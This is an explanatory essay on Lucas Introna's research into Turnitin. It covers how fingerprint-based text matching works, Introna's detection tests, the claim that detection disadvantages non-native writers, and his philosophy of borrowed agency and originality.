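# Lucas Introna on plagiarism-detection software, agency and originality

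## How Turnitin matches text, and how Introna tested it

Text-matching software compares a submitted text with a database and marks the passages that match. Universities use it to look for copied work in student essays, and Turnitin, a commercial service, leads the market. Lucas Introna, who studies the ethics of information technology at Lancaster University in England, has written about such software since 2004, often with his colleague Niall Hayes. Introna usually calls it a "plagiarism detection system", but one of his main claims is that this name is misleading. The software finds copied text, but a person has to decide whether the copying amounts to plagiarism. He and Hayes also argue that detection disadvantages people writing in a second language the most, and that the software changes what students and teachers think originality is.

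Introna came to the subject through the philosophy of technology. According to Lancaster University's *Professor Lucas Introna*, he taught information systems at the University of Pretoria and then, from 1995 to 2000, at the London School of Economics, and he draws on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger and Michel Foucault. He also sat on Lancaster's working group on plagiarism in 2002 and 2003. Turnitin was one of several technologies he studied. Lancaster University's *Addressing the Inherent Biases in Automated Systems* reports that earlier studies in the same programme had found that search engines systematically favour certain kinds of site and that cash machines are designed for able-bodied users.

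British universities had several reasons to want the software in the early 2000s. They had long relied on teachers to notice plagiarism while tutoring students and marking essays, but this became very hard with more students per teacher and far more text online to draw on. Press reports of cheating and websites selling ready-made essays added some panic. Turnitin's advertising appealed to this worry with the slogan "Cope with 120 students as if they were 30", which *We Shape Technologies / Technologies Shape Us* reproduces. Public money was also available. Times Higher Education's *I could not have put it better* describes a Plagiarism Advisory Service funded by the Joint Information Systems Committee, a body that supported computing in British higher education and offered universities a detection program. Introna and Hayes gave a paper at the service's first conference in June 2004.

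Supporters of the software also argued that it was fairer. A teacher without software tends to suspect plagiarism when an essay's style suddenly changes, and these changes are most noticeable in the work of weak students and those writing in a foreign language. Software runs the same check on everybody, so it ought to create a "level playing field". Introna takes this argument seriously, but much of his work on Turnitin tries to show that the software still leaves some students at a disadvantage.

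The Higher Education Funding Council for England funded that work, awarding £215,000 in 2004 to Hayes, Introna and Edgar Whitley of the London School of Economics for a project called "Plagiarism, Computers and Values". According to Lancaster University, the project ran from January 2005 to December 2007, with a further phase in 2008 to share the results with other institutions. The researchers studied how students in Greece, India and China learn to write, and how the software selects text to flag.

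Introna made the philosophical case for looking inside the software in a 2007 article, "Maintaining the reversibility of foldings". He begins by rejecting what he calls the tool view, which holds that technology is neutral and that moral questions arise only about the ends people use it for. Its best-known form is the slogan that guns do not kill people, people do. Someone who holds this view of Turnitin will worry about whether teachers are properly trained and read the reports carefully. Introna thinks those worries start too late, because by the time a teacher opens a report, designers have already decided which sources the database holds, how much unbroken text counts as a match and how the result appears on the screen. Even a teacher who wants only to be fair relies on those decisions when marking, without having seen them.

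His alternative is "disclosive ethics", which means revealing the choices built into a system so that the people they affect can dispute them. The "foldings" of the title are these choices, hidden inside the technology, and keeping them reversible means keeping it possible to unfold them. This is difficult when the system is a trade secret, and it requires a philosopher to learn how a computer compares two pieces of text.

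### Fingerprinting

Text-matching software computes a fingerprint for each document, a small set of numbers, and compares the fingerprints. It does this because comparing two documents character by character is slow, is disrupted by changes in spacing or formatting, and works poorly on an essay that takes a little from each of several sources. Introna puts the smallest fingerprints at 0.54 per cent of the original document's size.

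Turnitin keeps its algorithm secret. Introna instead studied published methods, above all the one that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, in *Winnowing*, set out in 2003, and then checked what he had learned against Turnitin's behaviour. Their own worked example uses a line of sing-song verse:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the text | A do run run run, a do run run |
| Strip spaces, punctuation and capitals | adorunrunrunadorunrun |
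| Cut into overlapping groups of five characters | adoru, dorun, orunr, runru and so on, 17 groups in all |
| Turn each group into a number | 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50, 17, 98 and so on |
| Keep a sample of the numbers | 17, 17, 8, 39, 17 |

The fourth step uses a hash function, a formula that always gives the same number for the same group of characters and very rarely gives the same number for different groups. A shared number is therefore very good evidence of a shared group of characters. (The numbers in the table are made up.)

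The last step is to choose which numbers to keep. There are almost as many groups as there are characters, so an index of every number would be larger than the documents themselves. Keeping every tenth number, say, would save space, but adding a single letter at the start of a document would shift all the positions, and the copy would no longer match its source. Some earlier systems kept only the numbers divisible by a fixed figure. This method still works when text is inserted, but it leaves gaps. When Schleimer and colleagues tried it on 500,000 web pages, it kept nothing from one stretch of nearly 30,000 characters.

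Winnowing slides a window along the sequence of numbers and keeps the smallest number in each window, or the rightmost one if two tie. With a window four numbers wide, the first window in the example holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, and the rule picks 17. The rule picks the same 17 from the next two windows, but winnowing records it only once. Because of such repeats, the fourteen overlapping windows contribute only five numbers.

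If the groups are *k* characters long and the window is *w* numbers wide, the method is guaranteed to find any shared string of at least *w* + *k* − 1 characters, which in the example is 4 + 5 − 1 = 8. Suppose that a second document contains the words "do run run". Without spaces, they make the eight-character string "dorunrun", whose four groups yield the numbers 74, 42, 17 and 98. These fill one window. Since the choice of number depends only on what is inside the window, the method keeps the 17 from both documents and finds the match wherever the words occur in either. It may miss shared strings of five, six or seven characters, and it deliberately ignores shorter ones, because a word like "the" occurs in every English document and so is not evidence of copying.

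Real settings are much larger. In their web experiment, Schleimer and colleagues used groups of 50 characters and windows of 100 numbers. These settings kept about 2 per cent of the numbers and were guaranteed to find any shared string of 149 characters, or about thirty English words. Longer groups produce fewer accidental matches but miss more copying, and the mathematics does not determine the right balance, so somebody has to choose the settings. The aim of disclosive ethics is to expose built-in decisions of this sort.

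It is uncertain how closely Turnitin's method resembles winnowing. But Introna's argument assumes only that Turnitin looks for unbroken strings of some minimum length. Many other schemes also do this, and an outsider can test whether Turnitin does.

### The tests

Introna and his colleagues tested how much of the available text Turnitin could recognise and what happened when somebody altered a copied passage.

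For the first test, they picked 103 fragments from places where students were likely to find material, some on the open web and some behind passwords, and submitted them to Turnitin. It detected 47 of them, or 45.6 per cent. When they repeated the test with 15,308 fragments, it detected 48.4 per cent. They counted a fragment as detected if Turnitin matched more than 24 per cent of it, the upper limit of the green band in Turnitin's reports. Turnitin had set that limit to allow for chance matches and legitimate quotation. The exact cut-off probably matters little for a fragment copied in full, since the score should be far higher if the source is in the database.

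Introna attributes the misses to gaps in Turnitin's database. Turnitin claimed at the time to have collected 9.5 billion web pages, which would be about 83 per cent of the web, based on an outside estimate of 11.5 billion pages. But those figures leave out much of what students are supposed to read, because academic journals were largely behind passwords and Turnitin's web crawler could not reach them.

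He rightly warns that he is not claiming the results would hold generally. With 103 fragments, chance alone could move the rate by ten percentage points either way. The larger sample reduces that to less than one point, but it doesn't fix the more serious problem that the rate depends on where the fragments come from. The rate would presumably have been much higher if all the fragments had come from open web pages, and much lower if they had all come from subscription journals. Nobody knows whether students copy from these sources in the same proportions as the sample.

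The match rate for fragments can also understate or overstate the share of copying students who are caught. Introna concludes that a student who takes something from the web has a less than even chance of detection, which is right for one passage. But a student who copies three passages from three unrelated sources, each with a 48.4 per cent chance of being in the database, has an 86 per cent chance that at least one will match. On the other hand, a single matching passage in a long essay may leave the overall score low enough for a busy marker to ignore.

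The editing tests were smaller, and Introna describes them as preliminary. Turnitin entirely missed some lightly altered passages, including one of about 300 words, but caught an unchanged run of only 26 words. The amount of editing was a poor guide to whether a passage would match, since a small change was sometimes enough to prevent a match while some heavily reworked passages still produced one. These results are what one would expect from a program that looks for unbroken strings of text, and they are good evidence that Turnitin worked in roughly that way. A human reader would find them perverse, because the 300-word passage took far more from its source than the 26-word one did.

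The test is weaker evidence of how often altered copying escaped detection in practice. The researchers wrote the passages to probe the software, and a handful of passages can show that a weakness exists but not how often students benefit from it. Introna was interested in which students would benefit. Rewording a sentence without losing its meaning takes a good command of English, and he and Hayes based their argument about non-native writers on this.

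### Copying and plagiarism

Introna thinks many teachers conclude that a student is guilty of plagiarism if Turnitin flags their work and innocent if it doesn't. He warns against both conclusions. His tests provide evidence about whether this reasoning is sound, but they don't measure how many teachers reason this way.

As the numbers show, a clean report does not prove that the student copied nothing. The source may have been missing from the database, or the student may have reworded the text enough to break up the matching strings. A clean report does rule out long verbatim copying from any source that Turnitin holds.

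The second conclusion would fail even if the database held every text ever written, because copying and plagiarism are different. The Oxford English Dictionary defines plagiarism as wrongfully appropriating another person's ideas, or the expression of those ideas, and publishing them as one's own. Software can compare expressions, but it cannot determine whether the appropriation was wrongful or whether the writer meant to pass the words off as their own. If a student restates someone else's idea in entirely new language, the software has nothing to match. Introna points out that Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary referred to stealing "the thoughts or writings of another", and that the stress on expression came later in the eighteenth century, to give authors rights over their wording. Text-matching software fits the later definition much better than the earlier one.

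Not all copying is plagiarism, and some plagiarism involves no copied words. In *Plagiarism Detection Systems and International Students*, Introna and Hayes (2007) object to a "punitive legalistic approach" that treats the two as the same. *A cheat, moi?*, published in Times Higher Education in 2009, made the same point to a general academic readership.

A study unconnected to Introna gives an idea of how wide the gap between matching text and plagiarism can be. Sorokina, Gehrke and colleagues at Cornell University ran a version of winnowing that works with whole words on 284,834 research papers from arXiv, an online archive of physics, mathematics and computer science. They found 17,621 pairs of papers that shared several distinctive sentences but had no listed author in common. Judged by the matches alone, every pair would be suspected plagiarism. The researchers then used rules to exclude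 pairs with a likely innocent explanation, such as two authors from the same group reusing an earlier joint article, and to set aside milder cases in which one paper cited the other's author. That left 677 pairs, under 4 per cent of the original total.

They read the first 20 of those closely and judged 16 to be clear plagiarism. The other four included two papers quoting the same passage from Einstein, and one author whose name had two spellings in the Roman alphabet. Sorokina and colleagues also found that their rules had set aside theses with tens of pages copied word for word from sources that the writer had acknowledged but not put in quotation marks. The proportions would be different for student essays than for physics papers. But nearly all the work of deciding which matches were plagiarism came after the software had finished matching, and it required facts about the authors that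 fingerprints don't contain.

Turnitin does not dispute any of this in principle. In an early document quoted in *We Shape Technologies / Technologies Shape Us*, the company states that its service detects "patterns of matching text" and that deciding whether a match is plagiarism takes human judgement. The disagreement is about whether such a statement helps much when a teacher has 120 essays to mark and a coloured score next to each one.

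### Turnitin since the tests

Introna's percentages describe a database of the 2000s and should not be used to estimate what Turnitin finds today. The weakness seems to have persisted for some years, though. In *Replicated Text Detection*, Schorn (2015) repeated a test she had first run at the University of Texas in 2007. She asked librarians and writing instructors which sources students used, and had six essays put together that reproduced text from those sources. She concluded that Turnitin's performance had not improved since 2007. Six essays is a very small sample, and Schorn did not present it as fully representative, but she paid more attention than most testers to what students actually use when choosing her sources.

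The database has since grown a great deal. The University of Western Australia's *Summary of how Turnitin works*, last updated in December 2025, puts it at more than 45 billion web pages, 130 million journal articles and 150 million student papers, and lists Sage, Emerald, Gale and EBSCO among the suppliers of content. Agreements with publishers address the cause Introna gave for most of the misses, so a repeat of his first test would very likely produce a higher detection rate. How much higher is hard to guess, because these counts don't show how much material exists in total or which parts of it students use. Turnitin's own help pages are vaguer, citing "billions" of web pages and "thousands" of periodicals and journals.

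Turnitin's matching has also changed, at least in what it shows the marker. As of mid-2026, Turnitin advertises comparison across 170 languages and a panel that warns of replaced or hidden characters, which suggests that some students had learned to disguise copied text in ways a reader would not notice. Trinity College Dublin's *Viewing the Enhanced Similarity Report* describes for its staff a redesigned report that sorts matches into categories and gives more context about each source. This helps somewhat with the second of the two mistaken conclusions, because a marker can more easily tell a quotation from an unacknowledged passage. Turnitin sells detection of AI writing and AI paraphrasing as an addition to the basic product.

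On the central point, Turnitin now says much the same as Introna. Its help page answers "No" to the question of whether it checks for plagiarism, and explains that the percentage is "not a plagiarism score", that a paper full of properly cited quotations can score high, and that "a human review is always required".

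## The argument that detection is unfair to non-native writers, 2005–2011

A human review is most useful when the reviewer knows which students the software tends to flag. Introna and Hayes argue that it catches people writing in a second language more often than fluent writers who have copied just as much. Introna (2014), in *Towards a post-human intra-actional account of sociomaterial agency (and morality)*, gives the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

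1. The software reports a match only if a submitted text keeps a long enough unbroken string from a source.
2. People writing in a second language, and novices in a discipline, keep longer strings than fluent experts do, because they are afraid of losing the meaning.
3. Fluent writers can reword what they copy without losing the meaning, and this breaks up the strings.
4. So if two students copy the same amount, the software is more likely to flag the one with weaker English.
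5. Keeping a long string doesn't show an intention to cheat, and breaking one up doesn't show honesty. The software therefore separates unskilled copiers from skilled ones, not cheats from honest students.

Introna's tests of Turnitin support the first premise well. Changing a single word could hide a whole copied sentence if the word was in the right place, often between the seventh and fourteenth words. This also makes the third premise plausible, since changing the middle of a sentence without spoiling it takes some command of grammar. The second premise most needs evidence, which can't come from studying the software because the premise is about how people write.

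### Patch-writing

Rebecca Moore Howard, an American scholar of writing, introduced the term patch-writing for composing a text from copied fragments and partly rewording them by deleting some words, changing the grammar or substituting synonyms one at a time. Howard thinks people do this when they are unsure of the material or the language, and that it can be a sincere attempt to work out what a text means.

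Hayes and Introna (2003), in *Alienation and Plagiarism*, agree and ask how else a newcomer is supposed to learn academic English. Teachers tell students to use their own words but also expect them to master a fixed set of technical terms. One Greek student told them, "Paraphrasing if you are not a native speaker is difficult." A British student pointed out that joining other people's sentences into an argument requires some understanding of the topic.

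Fluent experts also stay close to the wording of a text they find hard. Introna cites a 2001 study in which the psychologist Miguel Roig asked psychology professors to paraphrase a passage. Twenty-six per cent reused strings of five or more words without quotation marks when the passage came from a difficult journal article, compared with 3 per cent when it came from an introductory textbook. Introna infers that students who are new to a subject will do the same.

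Roig's result is good evidence that writers stay closer to their source's wording when the text is difficult, so it supports the part of the second premise about novices. It supports the part about second-language writers only by analogy, because Roig compared texts rather than groups of speakers. Five words is a short string, and the percentages don't show how many professors kept a string long enough for Turnitin to match.

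Patch-writing supports the argument less well than Hayes and Introna suggest. They warned in 2003 that Turnitin's fingerprinting would "most certainly" detect it as plagiarism. But patch-writers delete words and swap synonyms, which breaks up matching strings. The 300-word passage that escaped Turnitin in Introna's tests had a change at roughly every seventh to tenth word, so a diligent patch-writer could get a clean report. The students at risk are those who leave long stretches of copied text unchanged.

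### What the students said

Hayes and Introna began with students at their own university, Lancaster. They reported the research in a working paper, *Alienation and Plagiarism*, and in a journal article, *Cultural values, plagiarism, and fairness* (2005). They gave a questionnaire, adapted from a well-known American survey of cheating, to students on two master's courses in management. All 46 students on one course returned it, as did 57 of about 80 on the other. They also held focus groups, organised by nationality or region, with 22 students from the first course and one from the second. The questions were about what students had done in their home countries before coming to Lancaster.

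| Students who said they had done this at least once | Asian (not Chinese) | Chinese | Greek | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied a few sentences without a reference | 75% | 56% | 57% | 56% |
| Copied almost word for word and handed it in as their own | 20% | 40% | 21% | 19% |
| Used forbidden notes in an exam | 0% | 30% | 43% | 0% |
| Helped someone else cheat in a test or exam | 80% | 40% | 79% | 0% |

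The first row is the most useful for the argument about Turnitin. British, Chinese and Greek students reported copying a few sentences at almost the same rate, and most students in every group thought it trivial or not cheating at all. If Turnitin flagged the foreign students more often for this, the survey would give little reason to think they did it more often.

The samples are very small, though. Nearly all the percentages for the Asian group are multiples of 20 or 25, which suggests that only four or five people answered each question. The Greek and British figures fit groups of about 14 and 16. Some students may also have been reluctant to confess, since one of the researchers stood at the door collecting the forms and both taught on the first course. The groups had also had unequal opportunities to copy, since most of the foreign students had written little coursework before they came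 to Britain. The Chinese students estimated that a whole first degree involved about one essay.

The focus groups give a better idea of why a student might copy. Students from Greece, India and China described courses built around a single textbook, with exams that rewarded them for reproducing it. An Indian student said that repeating the text word for word earned more marks than paraphrasing it. The Greek students thought this kind of exam was pointless and said that nearly everyone cheated in it. They also distrusted their professors and said that some gave certain students the exam paper in advance.

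Hayes and Introna call it "alienation" when students see an assessment as meaningless or rigged and so feel justified in cheating, even if they believe cheating is wrong. Hayes and Introna worry that British universities produce the same feeling by demanding skills nobody has taught non-native writers, and then punishing the ways these students try to cope.

Hayes and Introna (2005), in *Systems for the production of plagiarists?*, apply this to detection software and Asian learners in Britain, using published research and some of their own data. They describe academic writing as a community's practice that newcomers must learn. A university that treats Turnitin as a system for "detection and discipline" can mistake a newcomer's sincere attempts to write like a member for plagiarism and miss real cheating. Here they blame the way universities introduce and interpret the software more than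 the software itself.

### Greek students and imbrication

In *On sociomaterial imbrications*, Introna and Hayes (2011) develop the argument through a long-running case study of teaching, learning and assessment in Greek public universities. They use it to explain what happens when a student from that system has work checked by Turnitin in Britain. They claim that leaving detection to software can make "plagiarists" of some students who have not plagiarised, while others who did plagiarise pass as innocent.

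Introna and Hayes use "imbrication", which means overlapping like roof tiles, for human and technical actions that together produce an outcome nobody intended. For example, a student might have done well in Greece by reproducing a textbook. In Britain she is given a long reading list and has to write a critical essay, so she assembles one from sentences by several authors. Turnitin's designers chose unbroken strings of matching text as the sign of copying, and her teacher submits every essay to Turnitin to be fair. Nobody wants to single out Greek students, but she gets a high similarity index and has to explain herself, while a fluent classmate who copies a whole argument and changes every fourth word does not.

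The software shows the teacher the copied strings and their sources, but not the classmate's borrowed argument, the work the Greek student put into choosing and arranging her sentences, or the schooling that taught her to write this way. Introna and Hayes think that examining what becomes visible and invisible is the best way to understand how the software produces its unfair results. Introna later went further and denied that the human and technical contributions exist separately.

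The case study is a good way to find out why Greek students write as they do, but evidence about universities in Greece can't by itself show how many Greek students in Britain were accused, or how those cases ended. It is also debatable whether the Greek student in the example is innocent. *Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software*, a study of second-language writers in Hong Kong, quotes the Council of Writing Program Administrators' view that a student who tries to credit a source but does it clumsily has not plagiarised. A university that counts any unmarked copying as plagiarism, whatever the intention, would disagree, but it could still accept that the Greek student deserves a lighter penalty than someone who meant to deceive.

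### Whether anyone has measured it

Introna and Hayes infer from how the algorithm works and from research on writing that detection is unequal. They tested fragments of text, not essays by students with different first languages, and Introna's later accounts give no detection rates by language group.

Statements of this claim vary in confidence, and the more cautious ones match the evidence better. Introna's 2007 article on "foldings" describes the tests behind the claim as "preliminary work", and Introna and Hayes wrote in their chapter of the same year that misuse of the software "could lead to" unfair treatment. In its submission to the 2014 Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment of university research, Lancaster University presents it as an established finding that, among those who cheat, the software disproportionately identifies non-native speakers. Yet Introna (2016),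 in *Algorithms, Governance, and Governmentality*, calls disproportionate detection only "one potential outcome".

The Hong Kong study cites two comparisons of the two groups' writing. In research Ling Shi published in 2004, Chinese students borrowed text without attribution at a significantly higher rate than American undergraduates. In a 2010 study of more than 1,000 assignments at a New Zealand university, John Walker found significantly more plagiarism among international students than among domestic ones, though two-thirds of the international students had not plagiarised.

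These results fit Introna's argument, but they could also occur if Turnitin treated everybody alike. Suppose it flags 20 out of 100 international students and 10 out of 100 domestic students. Perhaps 20 students in each group copied, and half of the domestic ones escaped by rewording. Or perhaps 20 international students and 10 domestic students copied, and Turnitin caught them all. Walker can't easily distinguish these possibilities, because he used Turnitin to find the copying. A proper test would start with essays whose copied passages were known, then compare the share that Turnitin matched in each group. Such a test would be fairly inexpensive, so it is frustrating that the claim has rested on inference for so long.

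The Hong Kong study couldn't make this comparison either, since all 44 participants were writing in a second language. Turnitin revealed patch-writing only sometimes, as one would expect if the rewording often breaks up the strings. The teacher who ran the study had earlier seen an innocent student score higher than one whom the institute expelled for repeated plagiarism. The decisive evidence against the expelled student was a 38 per cent match. The innocent student's essay contained several copied paragraphs because the assignment was to analyse them.

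Researchers have made this kind of comparison for detectors of AI-written text. These programs use features such as how predictable the wording is to estimate whether a language model produced it, rather than looking for a source. People with a limited vocabulary can also write predictably. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written by people for an English-language test. On average the detectors wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them, but they classified almost all the essays by American schoolchildren correctly. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues found no such bias in detectors they had built for essays from a graduate admissions test. In 2025 Ahmad Pratama tested three popular detectors on research abstracts and found that their errors disproportionately affected non-native authors. The bias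 is therefore real in some detectors but avoidable, and none of these studies is evidence about text-matching.

### Culture and the unaided teacher

One objection is that Hayes and Introna make too much of culture. They repeat an argument by the linguist Alastair Pennycook that Chinese students may see using an author's exact words as a form of respect. Dilin Liu responded to such claims in *Plagiarism in ESOL Students* (2005), arguing that Chinese culture does not condone plagiarism and that weak English and lack of writing practice explain more. In *Stealing or Sharing?*, Haitch (2016) likewise points to time pressure, language differences and unclear rules, and says that ethical differences between cultures also matter but are not the primary factor.

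Hayes and Introna can concede much of this. Their explanation already includes language, workload, family pressure and exams that reward memorisation, and their survey found that British students copied a few sentences as often as Chinese and Greek students did. Their argument about detection depends only on second-language writers keeping longer strings of words from their sources, and it holds equally well if the reason is vocabulary. The objection is stronger against their broader suggestion that punishing these students risks becoming "cultural imperialism".

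The other objection is that the software creates a "level playing field", since teachers without it also single out non-native writers. Many users welcome it as fairer. Graham-Matheson and Starr (2013), in *Is it cheating or learning the craft of writing?*, surveyed staff and students at Canterbury Christ Church University. About two-thirds of the students who had used Turnitin rated the experience positively, and fewer than one in twenty rated it negatively. Some who had not used it hoped it would stop others from gaining marks they didn't deserve. But only about 1,500 of the university's 18,000 students came from overseas, so the survey is weak evidence of how the software affects them.

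Introna accepts that teachers are biased in this way, but replies that Turnitin makes the unfairness worse and hides it inside a secret algorithm. He is especially worried about universities where administrators, who don't know the students as their teachers do, pick out suspected cases by the colour of the report.

Introna's point about secrecy is strong, but he has no measurements to show that the software is more biased than teachers are. It may well be less biased when students paste text unchanged. A teacher will probably miss a fluent paragraph pasted into a fluent student's essay, while Turnitin will match it if its source is in the database. The software would then narrow the gap between fluent and non-native writers for plain pasting and leave it open for reworded copying. Which effect is larger depends on how much fluent copiers reword, and Introna offers no evidence on that.

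### Teaching before punishment

Introna and Hayes want teachers to check the software's results carefully and to treat patch-writing as a stage in learning, so that students can discuss it openly and get help to move beyond it. They don't ask universities to stop using the software, but they say universities should find out how students were taught before they arrived, explain what a British essay requires and why, and give them substantial practice before the first assessment. Hayes complained in Times Higher Education that universities were using the software too early in students' careers. He added that ranking essays by the amount of copied text would probably put students who struggle with the language at the top.

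Teachers at the University of Huddersfield describe trying a similar approach in *Let them plagiarise*. Students discussed feedback on their work and explained what they understood plagiarism to be, and classes concentrated on academic writing for the four weeks before a second practice assignment. Many students said that before university they had not shared the institution's idea of plagiarism. This supports the case for teaching the rules first, to home students as well as those from abroad.

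In its 2014 submission, Lancaster claims that the research transformed writing support and teaching at at least 32 institutions, and that at least ten adopted less punitive policies. One of its examples is Southern Illinois University, where the policy is that staff should expect some unintentional patch-writing and allow time for revision. At the London School of Economics, members of a group considering Turnitin for doctoral theses called the research "very helpful". The students' union at Concordia University in Montreal used it in a campaign for fairer treatment of accused students.

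The university was describing its own impact in a submission meant to earn credit for it. Two of the four people it cites in support had worked on the project, one on its steering group and the other as its evaluator. The named examples make it believable that the research changed some policies and training. The university also claims "much fairer treatment of plagiarism cases", but it gives no figures for accusations or penalties before and after the changes.

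## Code, borrowed agency and originality, 2011–2014

In *The Enframing of Code*, Introna (2011) argues that nothing people write or do is entirely their own. By contrast, a university that treats patch-writing as a stage in learning still expects its students to end up writing in their own words. Introna published the article in the same year as the Greek case study, but it is much more philosophical and uses plagiarism mainly as an example. In his 2014 chapter, he set out a fuller theory of agency and applied it to Turnitin.

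### From speech to cut-and-paste

People often worry about code because software seems to change their lives from "under the surface", where they can't see it work. Introna thinks software is easier to understand as a recent case of something much older, which he calls encoding. An encoding is any rule-governed material practice that people must submit to in order to act through it. Writing is an example, because someone who writes a letter has to follow an alphabet, spellings and a grammar they did not choose in order to be understood.

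In return, the encoding extends her agency, which is her capacity to act or to make others act. Introna argues that such extensions are never exact or secure, that they require some sacrifice, and that they are performative, meaning that they help to bring about what they seem only to carry out. A letter, for example, reaches people the writer could never visit, but a stranger may open it or the recipient may misread it, and she needed years of schooling to write it. Once people can put agreements in writing, a spoken promise also starts to look unreliable, which nobody planned when they learned to write.

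Introna follows this pattern from speech to writing, then to mechanical writing and electronic writing. He thinks each change had many unexpected effects. The change to electronic writing matters most for plagiarism, and he explains it in the 2014 chapter using the work of Michael Heim, a philosopher of computing. According to Heim, people writing by hand think a sentence through before they write it down, whereas on a screen they write fragments first and work out what they think while rearranging them. Cut-and-paste makes it easy to move these fragments within a document, between a writer's own documents and, since the web and search engines arrived, from almost anyone else's documents.

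Reuse then becomes normal. Consultants recycle client reports, lawyers recycle contract clauses, and academics recycle arguments from their earlier papers. Good programmers build new applications largely from standard pieces of existing code. Where people value efficiency, writing from scratch can look wasteful. Introna can see why students who work this way and pay for their courses might wonder why they can't also pay somebody to write the essay.

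Heim's picture of handwriting seems too tidy, since many people have worked out their ideas by crossing things out. Introna also doesn't compare students who write by hand with students who type. The Greek students he and Hayes interviewed had reproduced textbooks from memory, so reuse doesn't require a computer. It is safer to say only that word processors made reuse much easier.

### Borrowed agency

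Introna moves from electronic writing to the much broader claim that all agency is borrowed, or "plagiarized", and is "never originally human". He argues that people can act only through encodings they did not invent and whose rules they must follow, so what they achieve never comes from them alone. They are "more or less skilful reusers", never authors. If they have any originality, it is their skill in adapting an encoding to their own purposes.

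Introna takes the idea of following a rule and exploiting it at the same time from the American philosopher Judith Butler. An "enabling constraint" limits people's actions but also makes them possible, as grammar does for a speaker. "Resignification" means repeating a word or practice in a way that changes its meaning. Butler's best-known example is "queer", an insult that gay activists adopted as a name for themselves. Introna says writers likewise submit to a code and "kidnap" it.

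Introna takes the image of the parasite from the French philosopher Michel Serres, who retells a fable in which rats feast on the leftovers in a tax collector's house. Serres points out that the tax collector was already living off what other people had produced, which makes him a parasite too. Introna concludes that people who want to be original have to be skilful parasites, since they can't avoid living off what others have made.

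Roland Barthes and other literary theorists had argued since the 1960s that writers make texts out of earlier texts. Introna extends this claim to action in general, where it is harder to accept. A letter-writer who needs an alphabet doesn't act alone, but something in the letter may still start with her. People also invented the alphabet, though Introna could reply that its inventors relied on earlier encodings, whose inventors relied on still earlier ones. Introna's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Phenomenological Approaches to Ethics and Information Technology*, describes a theory of this sort by Bernard Stiegler, who holds that humans and their tools developed together and that neither came first. If Stiegler is right, agency is never purely human or purely technical, and "borrowed" is a misleading word for something that has no original owner.

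### Authors and cheats

Even if everybody plagiarises, it doesn't follow that punishing a student for it is unfair. All writers may reuse other people's work, but some admit what they took and others hide it. A lawyer who copies a standard clause deceives nobody, because clients want a contract that works and don't care whether the lawyer could have invented it. But a teacher reads an essay as evidence of what the student understands, and an unmarked copied paragraph is false evidence. Introna puts "plagiarized" in quotation marks, which suggests that he is stretching the word on purpose. If it did apply to all human action, universities would need another word for handing in somebody else's essay.

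Introna's account of originality faces more difficulty. A fluent student who copies a whole argument and changes every fourth word is very skilful at reuse, and has turned both English and Turnitin's rules to his own purpose. If that makes his work original, he deserves his clean report, and it is hard to see why Introna and Hayes should object to it.

Introna can avoid this result by insisting on resignification, which requires borrowed material to take on a new meaning. The fluent copier fails this requirement by changing only the words, whereas a patch-writer may meet it by arranging many of the same words into an argument found in none of the sources. The 2014 chapter points out that writers can use someone's phrases to say something completely different. But this separates originality from honesty, because a brilliant collage without references is original by this standard and still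 misleads the person marking it.

The argument works better as a reason to ask who decides which borrowing is acceptable. A review in Critical Inquiry of Roger Kreuz's book on plagiarism describes originality as an ideology that makes some borrowings legitimate influence and others theft. Universities would still have to distinguish acceptable borrowing from plagiarism, but they could do so differently, and perhaps they should for people who are still learning the language.

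### How much comes from Heidegger

The word "enframing" in the 2011 title is the usual translation of *Gestell*, Heidegger's name for the modern outlook in which everything appears as a resource to be ordered and used. Heidegger contrasts an old wooden bridge, which lets a river run its course, with a hydroelectric plant, which turns the river into a supply of power on standby. In his view, people build the plant because they already see the river as power to be used.

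When Heidegger calls technology "a way of revealing", he means that it is part of a world in which things matter to people in particular ways, and that it makes things appear to them accordingly. In 2014 Introna gave the example of a security camera. A police officer uses it to zoom in on suspicious behaviour, and a passer-by covers his face or takes another route. The camera has these effects only because both live in a world where seeing people from a distance, or avoiding being seen, matters.

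On this view, a student with an essay due may see the web as a stock of passages ready for use. A university with too many essays to mark may see plagiarism as a problem that needs a technical solution, and so buy Turnitin. The student who copies and the university that tries to stop it would then share an outlook.

The 2011 article relies less on Heidegger than its title suggests. The abstract names only Butler and Serres, and the keywords include agency, code, originality, performativity and "post-human", but not Heidegger or enframing. A reader who had never heard of Heidegger could follow every step in the abstract, from encoding to skilful reuse. Introna's interest in him was long-standing, though, and *The Question Concerning Information Technology* (Introna, 2002) had already applied Heidegger's essay on technology to computers.

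This relative independence helps Introna, because many philosophers reject Heidegger's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports Andrew Feenberg's objection that people often have intimate relationships with artefacts that don't fit enframing. A student who loves her subject and uses cut-and-paste to shape an essay about it would be an example. Her case is a problem for Heidegger's account, but it doesn't undermine the claim that she is reusing a code.

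### The teacher who means to be fair

Heidegger matters more to the 2014 chapter, in which Introna combines him with Bruno Latour and Karen Barad. Latour, a French sociologist, held that an actor is less the source of an action than the target of many other things that make it act. Barad, an American physicist and philosopher, coined "intra-action" while interpreting Niels Bohr's work on quantum physics. Barad argues that a measuring instrument and the object it measures become distinct, with definite properties, only through the measurement, whereas "interaction" suggests that two separate things exist first and then affect each other.

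Introna thinks people and technology are related in the same way. On this view, essay rules, word processors, Turnitin and teachers together produce the "plagiarist", a type of student that did not already exist. This is plausible for the label, since universities differ on what counts as plagiarism. It is less plausible for what the student did, because he pasted the paragraphs before anybody ran the software. The physics is also only an analogy, since facts about measuring electrons are not evidence about marking essays.

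The chapter's main example is a teacher who, as in the Greek case, adopts Turnitin to be fair and ends up treating second-language writers unfairly. Introna calls this a "reversal of intentionality". The example depends on unequal detection, which nobody has properly measured, so it shows how this could happen to a fair-minded teacher but not that it happens to most.

To analyse such cases, Introna separates four things that shape one another. The table sorts his examples of cut-and-paste and plagiarism detection under them.

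| | Cut-and-paste | Plagiarism detection |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology allows or prevents | Moving any passage, unchanged, from one document to another | Finding unbroken strings, but not reworded ideas |
| Identities | The author as someone who assembles existing text | The "plagiarist", the innocent student, the fair teacher |
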